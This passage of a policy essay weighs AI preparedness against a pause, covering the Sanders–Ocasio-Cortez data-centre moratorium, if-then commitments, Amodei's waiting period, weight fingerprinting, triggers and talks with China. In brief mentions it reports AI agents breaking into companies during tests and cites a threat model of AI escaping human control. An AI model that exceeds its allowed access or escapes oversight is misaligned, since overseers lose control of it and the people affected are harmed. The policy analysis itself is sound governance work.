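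The money is a bigger problem than public opinion. In 1998, American tobacco companies agreed to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years, and many states came to rely on the payments. In 2003, an Illinois court ordered Philip Morris, one of the largest of these companies, to put up $12 billion before it could appeal against a verdict. More than 30 states that had sued the industry over the harm it did now helped Philip Morris by asking the court to reduce the sum, because they were afraid the company would stop paying them.

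AI could put governments in the same position. Data centres already provide about a third of the general revenue of Loudoun County in Virginia. When Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a national moratorium on data centres, the industry warned that it would cost jobs and "billions in local tax revenue", according to the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*. A public fund of AI shares would give everyone who received its dividends a reason to oppose a pause. Spreading the fund across many industries would weaken that reason. Councils could also spend data-centre taxes on one-off projects, such as replacing water pipes, so that they do not come to rely on the money for yearly costs such as teachers' salaries.

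Some preparations for a failed pause are especially hard to separate from racing. In *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Mowshowitz (2026) summarizes Alexander's reasoning that a pause needs public alarm, well-informed politicians and ways to verify compliance, while Plan C needs safety-minded people inside the leading companies. Telling those people to resign might help a pause but hurt Plan C. Mowshowitz replies that most such steps help both plans, though not equally. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argues that Plan C amounts to acceleration. He says its tone differs from the openly nationalist case for beating China, but in both cases people who consider themselves the good side build dangerous AI as fast as they can.

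Buterin's objection applies far more to companies than to governments. A hospital can replace its old scanners without anyone training a stronger model. But a government that gave a favoured AI company cheap electricity and public contracts to keep the side it preferred ahead would have chosen to continue AI development, even if it called the policy preparedness.

### Can safeguards slide into a ban?

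People who want AI to continue have the opposite worry, and the Sanders-Casar bill gives them some reason for it. Government testers now look for dangerous abilities so that developers can fix problems before release. Under the bill, the same results could be used to ban a model. A developer who expected such a law might well refuse to let officials test its models.

A pause can also become a ban without a vote. The pause in the bill ends only when a department that does not yet exist finishes its rules, and officials who would be blamed for a disaster have little reason to hurry. The AI industry fears a repeat of the long gap in American reactor construction, although regulation was only one cause of that gap.

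By resisting modest rules, however, companies may have made a ban more likely. According to Constantin, Hendrycks told the panel that he once preferred narrow technical rules, but after years in which companies kept such rules from passing, he now wants "a more blunt intervention". This is only one campaigner's account.

Some safeguards are also more likely than others to lead to a ban. Incident reports and whistleblower protection only give officials information, so Congress would still have to pass a law before anyone could ban a model. But if a model needs a licence, officials can stop it by not issuing one. Legislators can reduce that risk by specifying in law what a developer must show and setting a deadline for officials to decide.

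### Are job programmes a distraction?

In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI will kill everyone at about 50%. Anyone who believes that may see time spent on wage insurance as wasted.

Suppose AI poses a 50% risk of extinction, a pause would halve that risk, and an extra day of work by an influential senator would make a pause more likely by one in a million. With 8.2 billion people alive, that day would save about 2,050 lives on average (8.2 billion × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 1,000,000). If the risk were 1%, it would save 41. Either benefit could easily exceed that of a day spent on the rules for redirected benefit payments. But this kind of calculation can justify neglecting almost anything if someone invents a one-in-a-million effect on a large enough disaster. The senator's work might also make a pause less likely.

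Most of the people who would do the preparing have no influence over a pause. A benefits official in Leeds cannot negotiate with China, and a hospital technician would not bring a treaty closer by refusing to install updates. Preparing and pursuing a pause compete for the few people both need: senior ministers, leaders in Congress, and engineers who understand frontier models.

*Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (Jurkovic, 2026) makes the strongest case for concentrating on a pause. Jurkovic thinks superintelligence could arrive in early 2028 if nobody slows development, and that in many of the futures where it goes wrong, only a pause or a sharp slowdown within 6 to 12 months could have prevented disaster. Jurkovic therefore argues that most people without technical skills who work on AI safety should lobby AI companies or the state of California, or lobby Congress if there is an incident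 roughly ten times as severe as the one at Hugging Face.

This advice is for a small community of campaigners, and it would be a bad plan for a whole government. The advice also includes some preparation. Jurkovic wants technical experts to measure AI progress, track how companies use their computing power, and investigate incidents, because a pause would be hard to justify or enforce without that information. People who expect only a year or two of warning and people who expect decades could both vote to fund that work.

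Other people think talk of extinction is the distraction. In *Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI*, Faine Greenwood (2026) imagines that officials ignored the ordinary risks of drones, such as collisions with passenger jets, and instead paid bloggers to worry about superintelligent dogs learning to fly them. The joke depends on the danger from AI being just as fanciful, which is harder to defend now that AI agents have broken into real companies during tests. Still, if money for AI safety goes only to the most extreme dangers, work on the ordinary ones will go unfunded.

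The public seems able to worry about both catastrophic and immediate harms from AI. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Hoes and Gilardi reported experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Reading that AI might cause a catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe without making them less worried about bias or misinformation.

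A bitter dispute over whether AI should continue or stop could draw government staff away from preparing for it. Britain's National Audit Office found in *The government's preparedness for the COVID-19 pandemic* (2021) that the Cabinet Office's emergencies team had assigned 56 of its 94 staff to preparing for Britain to leave the European Union without a deal. That left fewer people to plan for anything else, including a pandemic. The risk that the dispute disrupts preparation may be greater than the risk that preparation interferes with the decision. A government could guard against this by giving routine preparation its own staff and budget, and forbidding ministers to divert either.

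The size of a measure matters too. Congress would need very little time to add a question about occupation to employers' wage reports, but work on a monthly payment to every adult could take a whole session and leave no time for a serious debate about a pause.

### What would a pause be for?

Joshua Achiam, a former head of mission alignment at OpenAI, has asked what a pause would be for. Its supporters give several answers. Sanders and Casar want time to set up a regulator, and Marcus wants better ideas for regulating AI and aligning it with human goals. Hendrycks wants companies to make their existing models more secure and help repair critical infrastructure. Lifland and colleagues want an international agreement.

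These tasks would take very different amounts of time. Engineers could fix many software flaws within months, while a regulator might need a couple of years to write its first rules. Nobody knows how long it would take to learn how to control superintelligence, or whether researchers could do it without stronger models to study. A six-month pause would be too short to complete all of these tasks. It is also fair to ask people who want to continue what that would achieve. They often promise cures for diseases, but Hendrycks said that, apart from Google, the frontier companies have few people working on health care, and some have one or none.

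Much of what Hendrycks and the bill's sponsors want to do during a pause is already on the preparedness agenda. This weakens the fear that preparing always favours continuing AI development. A country with trained inspectors, a tested way to report incidents and a list of hospitals that need new equipment would get more out of a pause than one that began hiring when the pause started. The prepared country would also be better protected if AI development never stopped.

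### Where the argument holds

The table applies the three claims to the main groups of measures.

| Measures | Good under every answer? | Do they leave the decision open? | Do they leave enough attention for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital backups, software repairs, DNA screening | Yes | Yes, if ministers are honest about their limits | Yes |
| Better hiring data, fast payment systems, benefits without a work history | Yes | Yes | Yes |
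| Environmental reporting and permits | Yes | Yes, if councils do not come to depend on data-centre taxes | Yes |
| Incident reporting, security for model weights, whistleblower protection | Yes | Mostly | Mostly |
| Capacity to monitor and halt training | Nearly | Yes, if using it to halt training takes a separate decision | No; it needs the same few experts and leaders |
| Licensed testing of new models | Only while development continues | No; a pass may reassure people and a refusal is a small ban | No |
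| Subsidies for data-centre power, a fund holding only AI shares | No | No; they give the state a reason to continue | Mostly |

A government can safely take the measures in the first four rows before it decides whether AI should continue or stop. Monitoring capacity is worth building early even though it competes for experts, because a government without it cannot enforce a halt. A government that adopts licences or subsidies has already made part of the decision, so legislators should debate them as choices about AI's future rather than as routine preparation.

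Leaving the decision open also becomes riskier over time. Frontier developers keep training stronger models while governments deliberate, so a government that has power over them but hasn't decided is, for now, letting them continue. This matters a great deal in Washington and Beijing, but hardly affects a health ministry in Portugal, which has years of useful work to do and no frontier developers to regulate. If superintelligence could arrive in early 2028, as Jurkovic thinks, a Congress that spent 2027 only on preparation would have allowed development to continue by default.

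## Can continuing be made conditional on being prepared?

If Congress spends 2027 only on preparation, AI development continues by default. Legislators could instead allow companies to build stronger models only while the country meets certain conditions. A *conditional moratorium* halts development until stated conditions are met. A *trigger* lets development continue until an observable condition, fixed in advance, sets off an agreed action.

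Two halts from the 1970s, each with a condition for ending it, turned out very differently. In July 1974 a group of American biologists asked colleagues everywhere to postpone certain gene-splicing experiments until they had studied the hazards. Seven months later, at a conference in Asilomar, California, scientists agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter precautions for more dangerous experiments. In 1976 California's legislature barred new nuclear plants until the federal government approved a proven way to dispose of their waste permanently. The government has not done so, and the ban still stands. The biologists could meet their condition themselves and badly wanted to, while California's depended on federal officials who had little to lose by missing it.

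### A halt until Congress acts

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would ban building or upgrading AI data centres until Congress passes laws on safety, workers and the environment. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the bill in March 2026, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a House version in June.

The federal government would have to approve AI products before release, to ensure that they are "safe and effective" and do not threaten, among other things, "the future of humanity". The gains from AI would have to "benefit workers, not just the wealthy owners of Big Tech companies", partly through policies "to prevent job displacement due to artificial intelligence". New data centres could not raise consumers' electricity bills, "exacerbate the threat of climate change or harm the environment", or receive subsidies. They would have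 to create union jobs, and affected communities could reject them.

Congress would decide when these conditions have been met, because the halt ends only when one of the new laws "expressly terminates the moratorium". Judges would therefore not have to rule on whether workers have benefited enough. But the conditions would have little legal force, since a later Congress could repeal the moratorium without meeting any of them, so in practice they are an opening offer in a negotiation. If Congress deadlocked, the halt would continue. The energy secretary could use subpoenas and inspections to check compliance, and could refuse future permits to companies that broke the rules.

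The bill would pause the construction of data centres, though Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez describe it as "a reasonable pause to the development of AI" (Office of Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). Companies could still train models in their existing data centres, and better training methods would keep improving the results, though probably more slowly.

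WRTV's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026) called the bill unlikely to advance in either chamber of the current Congress. But Broadband Breakfast reports that Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House committee that received the bill, also wants a national moratorium. His party gained ground in the November elections.

### Promises tied to test results

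An if-then commitment ties a safeguard to a measured ability. For example, if a model can help a beginner make a dangerous virus, the company must protect the model's weights against skilled thieves before going further. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading developers promised to set such thresholds. METR notes that, in the extreme case, they committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep the risks below their thresholds.

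*Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, distinguishes several kinds of threshold. A capability threshold concerns what a model can do. A risk threshold is a numerical level of risk, such as a given probability of a certain number of deaths. A compute threshold is an amount of training computation, like the 10²⁵ operations in EU law. An outcome threshold describes a scenario that must not happen. Companies mostly rely on capability thresholds because nobody can yet calculate the risks reliably.

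Anthropic acted on its commitment in May 2025, when it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would help people make biological weapons. It added the stronger protections without waiting for proof that the model had crossed the threshold. But Anthropic had set the threshold, run the tests and interpreted the results itself, and a company can also change its commitments. OpenAI said in April 2025 that it might relax its requirements if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to stop training if it could not make a model safe enough, arguing that a halt by one company would achieve little while others continued. Voluntary commitments of this kind are therefore weakest under intense competition, when they are most needed.

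Testing one model at a time can also miss the danger. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) objects that risks increasingly come from the software around a model and the computing power behind it. Tech Policy Press' *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* cites research in which a team of AI agents did 4.3 times as well as single-agent systems on a test of finding security weaknesses. A model that stays below a threshold by itself could cross it as part of a team, so testers need to examine the system that the company plans to run.

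### Waiting before a model helps build the next

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" but wants a law that slows the feedback loop in which AI builds better AI. The law would bar a company that had trained a model with "significantly greater capabilities" from using it to improve future models for perhaps 60 to 90 days, and an agency could make the wait much longer. He would also write into law if-then thresholds that let officials block the training or use of a model whose safety and security had not kept up with its abilities. In *AI*, Parekh (2026) lists this among five principles in the essay.

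A waiting period is easier to check than a judgement about risk, because checking it only requires counting days. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) describes one method. The company runs the model's weights through a formula that produces a short fingerprint, and sends it to an auditor. Changing even one weight would change the fingerprint. If the company later uses the model for research, the auditor can confirm that the required number of days has passed since the fingerprint arrived, without ever holding the weights. In an emergency, the auditor could let the company use one model early to deal with a specific incident.

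The fingerprint proves when a company registered a model, but it doesn't rule out that the company is running other, unregistered models. Evaluators with access to the company's computers would have to look for those. A company might also improve its models in many small steps and say that none was "significantly" better than the last. annawang proposes comparing each version with the last model that completed its wait, so that small steps add up.

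Anthropic has begun with a 14-day wait, during which its staff may still use the new model for safety and security work. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) cites competition and pressure from investors as the reasons the wait is shorter than the recommended 60 to 90 days. Amodei calls the wait an experiment, so Anthropic can end it at any time.

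SB 27, a California bill introduced on 8 December, would make such a wait compulsory from April 2027 for companies that spend more than $1 billion a year on frontier research. It would also cap the share of their computing power that they may use for that research. Its sponsors have left the length of the wait and the size of the cap blank. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who advised one of the bill's co-sponsors, strongly support it in *Analyzing SB 27* but identify a serious loophole. The rules exempt models trained with less than 10²⁵ operations, and training methods have improved so much that a new model below that threshold may outperform an older one above it. Independent checks of how companies divide their computing power would not start until October 2028, a year and a half after the cap takes effect.

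### Tools first, decision later

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), signed by 1,386 employees of AI companies, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for controlling the pace of automated AI research. It does not propose a threshold or call for waiting. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Ilya Sutskever, who runs the company Safe Superintelligence, wants to build the tools "before we need them".

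This is the easiest of the four designs to support, because people who disagree about whether to slow down can agree that it should be possible. Its weakness is that a government could fund research on tools for slowing down for years and never use them. A deadline for officials to demonstrate a working system would help.

| Design | What people measure | Who rules on it | If they disagree | Rivals abroad | How anyone checks |
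|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre moratorium | Whether Congress has passed certain laws | Congress | The halt continues | Cannot buy American AI hardware without similar laws | Subpoenas, inspections, permits |
| If-then commitment | What a model can do in tests | Usually the company | The company decides | Not bound | Published reports; outside evaluators if the company lets them in |
| Waiting period | Days since a much stronger model was ready | An agency, under Amodei's plan | Use begins after the wait unless the agency extends it | Not bound | Fingerprints; evaluators inside the company |
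| *Pacing the Frontier* | Nothing yet | Nobody yet | Undecided | The signatories want an international system | Methods still to be developed |

### What can a government do in 90 days?

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score has been rising by about 14 points a year, so 90 days of progress comes to about 3.5 points (14 × 90 ÷ 365). Epoch set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. A complete 90-day halt would therefore delay progress equal to about a sixth of the gap between those two models.

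The table converts other delays at the same rate. The figures for longer delays are only a guide to scale, since nobody expects progress to stay this steady for years.

| Task | Typical time | Index points at 14 a year |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's wait | 14 days | 0.5 |
| Outside testing of a model before release | 6 days to 2.5 months | 0.2 to 3 |
| Proposed legal wait | 60 to 90 days | 2.3 to 3.5 |
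| Recruiting one US federal employee | About 100 days | 4 |
| Passing California's SB 53 | Almost 9 months | 10 |
| Passing the EU's AI Act | Over 3 years | 46 |
| Building a long-distance power line | 4 to 8 years | 56 to 112 |

*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, gives the testing times for OpenAI models from 2024. METR had six days with o1-preview, and outside experts had about two and a half months with GPT-4o before its launch. A 90-day wait would give every tester more time than either group had. But 90 days is too short to hire an inspector or pass a law, so a government can use the wait well only if it already has the staff and the legal powers.

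Amodei's wait is also weaker than a halt, because research continues with the previous model. Suppose, for illustration, that each new model lets researchers work 25% faster than the one before. In a 60-day wait, researchers using the older model would do work that would take 48 days with the new one, so they would lose 12 days. Over ten generations of models, they would lose 120 days.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, got a similar answer from a much more detailed model built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In that model, a 14-day wait delayed superintelligence by 37 days. The group's own estimate, in Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, is that a 60-to-90-day wait would delay the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. Both calculations use the same model,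 so their agreement is little evidence that the model is right. All of these delays are much shorter than the "extra year or two" that Amodei said in September could greatly reduce the danger.

The 60-day legal wait would at least be longer than the usual interval between models. R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026) cites a tracker in which the median gap between a leading laboratory's frontier releases was 49 days in the first part of 2026. A company would therefore often finish a newer model before it could use the previous one for research.

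Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, was almost speechless at how inadequate he found the 14 days. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) assumes that AI will escape human control after six more generations and that no progress happens during each wait. Even under these generous assumptions, the waits give humanity only 84 more days. He argues that a company on course to destroy the world should delay that outcome regardless of what its competitors do.

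Anthropic has also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei called this "very substantial" for a company whose American rivals are rarely more than a few months behind or ahead (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Lifland estimates that it will delay dangerous abilities by only two or three days, since the company's other research continued. Both may be correct, because Amodei is describing the commercial cost and Lifland the effect on AI progress. The delay may have done more good through the work it allowed. Anthropic says it moved staff to security and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its own systems, which would be worth having even if the next model arrived on time.

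### When should a trigger go off?

The government can wait for economic harm to appear before it triggers aid. If unemployment rises and payments start two months late, families may fall behind on their rent, but the government can pay them the missed amount. By waiting, it also learns who lost work and where. This supports the advice of Sarma and colleagues to base workforce measures on what happens in the labour market.

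The harm from an engineered pandemic can't be remedied afterward, so a trigger for that kind of risk has to go off early enough for the response to be ready before the danger arrives. The margin between the trigger and the danger level should be roughly the speed of progress multiplied by the time the response takes. Suppose testers believed that models would become dangerous at a certain score on Epoch's index, and that the protections would take six months to put in place. At 14 points a year, the trigger would have to be at least 7 points below the dangerous score. If faster AI research doubled the rate of progress, the margin would have to be 14 points, plus an allowance for errors in the tests. A single index is too crude in practice, but the same reasoning applies to a test of virus-making skill.

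Early triggers also cause more false alarms, and a government that halted the whole industry after each one would soon lose public support. It is better to respond to early signs with modest, reversible actions and keep drastic ones for stronger evidence. For instance, an unexpected jump in a model's biology score could lead to extra tests and a warning to DNA suppliers, while a confirmed result could stop the model's release.

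The measurements also have to be frequent. Sarma and colleagues warn that annual assessments would be too slow if AI transforms society in the late 2020s. One trigger they suggest for reconsidering government plans is AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. At Anthropic, the share of research work that AI did with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% in five months, so an official who checked once a year could easily have missed the whole rise.

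### What happens while people argue

A company and an agency will sometimes disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold. If nobody can block the release, the company can release the model before the disagreement is resolved. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that the government could block a release under Anthropic's framework, but the evaluator in OpenAI's proposal for federal rules could not.

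The default also determines who wants a quick decision. A developer that may proceed when officials run out of time gains from an understaffed agency, while one that must wait for their decision has a good reason to lobby for more inspectors. Sylvester (2024) reports that between 1995 and 2014 American agencies missed over 1,400 of the deadlines Congress had set for them, more than half the total.

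Congress has used this incentive before. *Statutory Deadlines for Agency Regulation* (Wu 2025) discusses "hammer" provisions, which impose a penalty if an agency fails to act in time. In 1984 Congress banned companies from burying untreated hazardous waste after certain dates unless the Environmental Protection Agency had set treatment standards by then. The agency largely met the deadlines, probably because the companies now wanted the standards too. A halt on AI models could work similarly if one agency had a clear task and enough money to finish it. The incentive would work less well for the data-centre moratorium, because a divided Congress has to act.

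### China and the conditions for a deal

The Chinese and US governments have responded coolly to the idea of slowing down. In September 2026, two days after Amodei's first essay on slowing down, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance, according to *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026). President Trump also played down the calls for a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI, wins". John Strand, who owns a security company, told TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier* that slowing down works only if each side believes the other will do the same.

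But the essay China was reacting to also asked Washington not to sell China advanced chips or the machines that make them, as Stan (2026) notes in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. Beijing predictably disliked a plan to slow everyone down while keeping the United States ahead, so its reaction is weak evidence of how it would answer an offer on equal terms. President Xi Jinping has called for a global framework for AI governance, and the two governments have since agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

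A short wait may not need China's agreement. Amodei believes American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If the legal wait lasted 3.5 to 5 months, as Lifland estimates, it would use up about a third to four-fifths of that lead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that the lead is large enough for reasonable precautions. Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe would take many years, which no lead could cover. The pause he proposes would also show China that the United States was serious, and if talks with China failed, he would resume development as slowly as possible.

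The data-centre moratorium bill would put pressure on other countries by banning exports of American AI hardware to any country without comparable laws. Probably no country has laws on all the subjects in the bill, so the ban would at first apply to Japan and Britain as well as China. Some countries might pass the laws, but others would buy Chinese chips.

Countries could also make their promises conditional on one another. The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which cut the use of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, took effect in less than 16 months, once 11 countries accounting for two-thirds of consumption had ratified it. The 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty needs all 44 countries on a list to ratify it, including India, Pakistan and North Korea, and has never come into force. A treaty on the pace of AI would need the United States and China, because almost all frontier developers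 are in those two countries. Requiring everyone else to join first would let dozens of governments block a deal that barely affects them.

### When a condition amounts to a ban

Opponents of a moratorium can fairly say that a condition nobody can meet amounts to a ban. The moratorium bill has at least two conditions that may be impossible to meet, because no policy can prevent every job loss from AI, and any large data centre that draws on a mixed grid adds to climate change. The bill's sponsors also quote a call to prohibit superintelligence until there is a "broad scientific consensus" that it can be built safely and clear public support for it. Nobody has specified how many scientists make a consensus, or who would decide whether one exists.

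Supporters of the condition might reply that companies should bear the burden of proof. A drug company may not sell a medicine it cannot show is safe, and few people call that a ban on medicine. The reply is a good one when a company can run a trial that would settle the question. If no such trial exists for superintelligence, the condition is an indefinite ban, and supporters should defend it as one.

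Companies are tempted to do the opposite and propose conditions they have already met. A rule that lets development continue as long as each developer publishes a safety framework would have changed almost nothing in 2026, because the leading developers had already published one.

Before voting on a condition, legislators can ask its author what evidence would or would not satisfy it, and who could produce that evidence. For example, they could require a data centre's owner to pay for enough new clean power to match its use in every hour of the year, rather than require that the data centre not worsen climate change. An engineer could check that from meter readings, and some developers could comply. If nobody can make a condition that precise, a fixed end date would at least force a second vote. New York's data-centre moratorium ends after a year at the latest, so anyone who wants to extend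 it will have to explain what the extra time is for.
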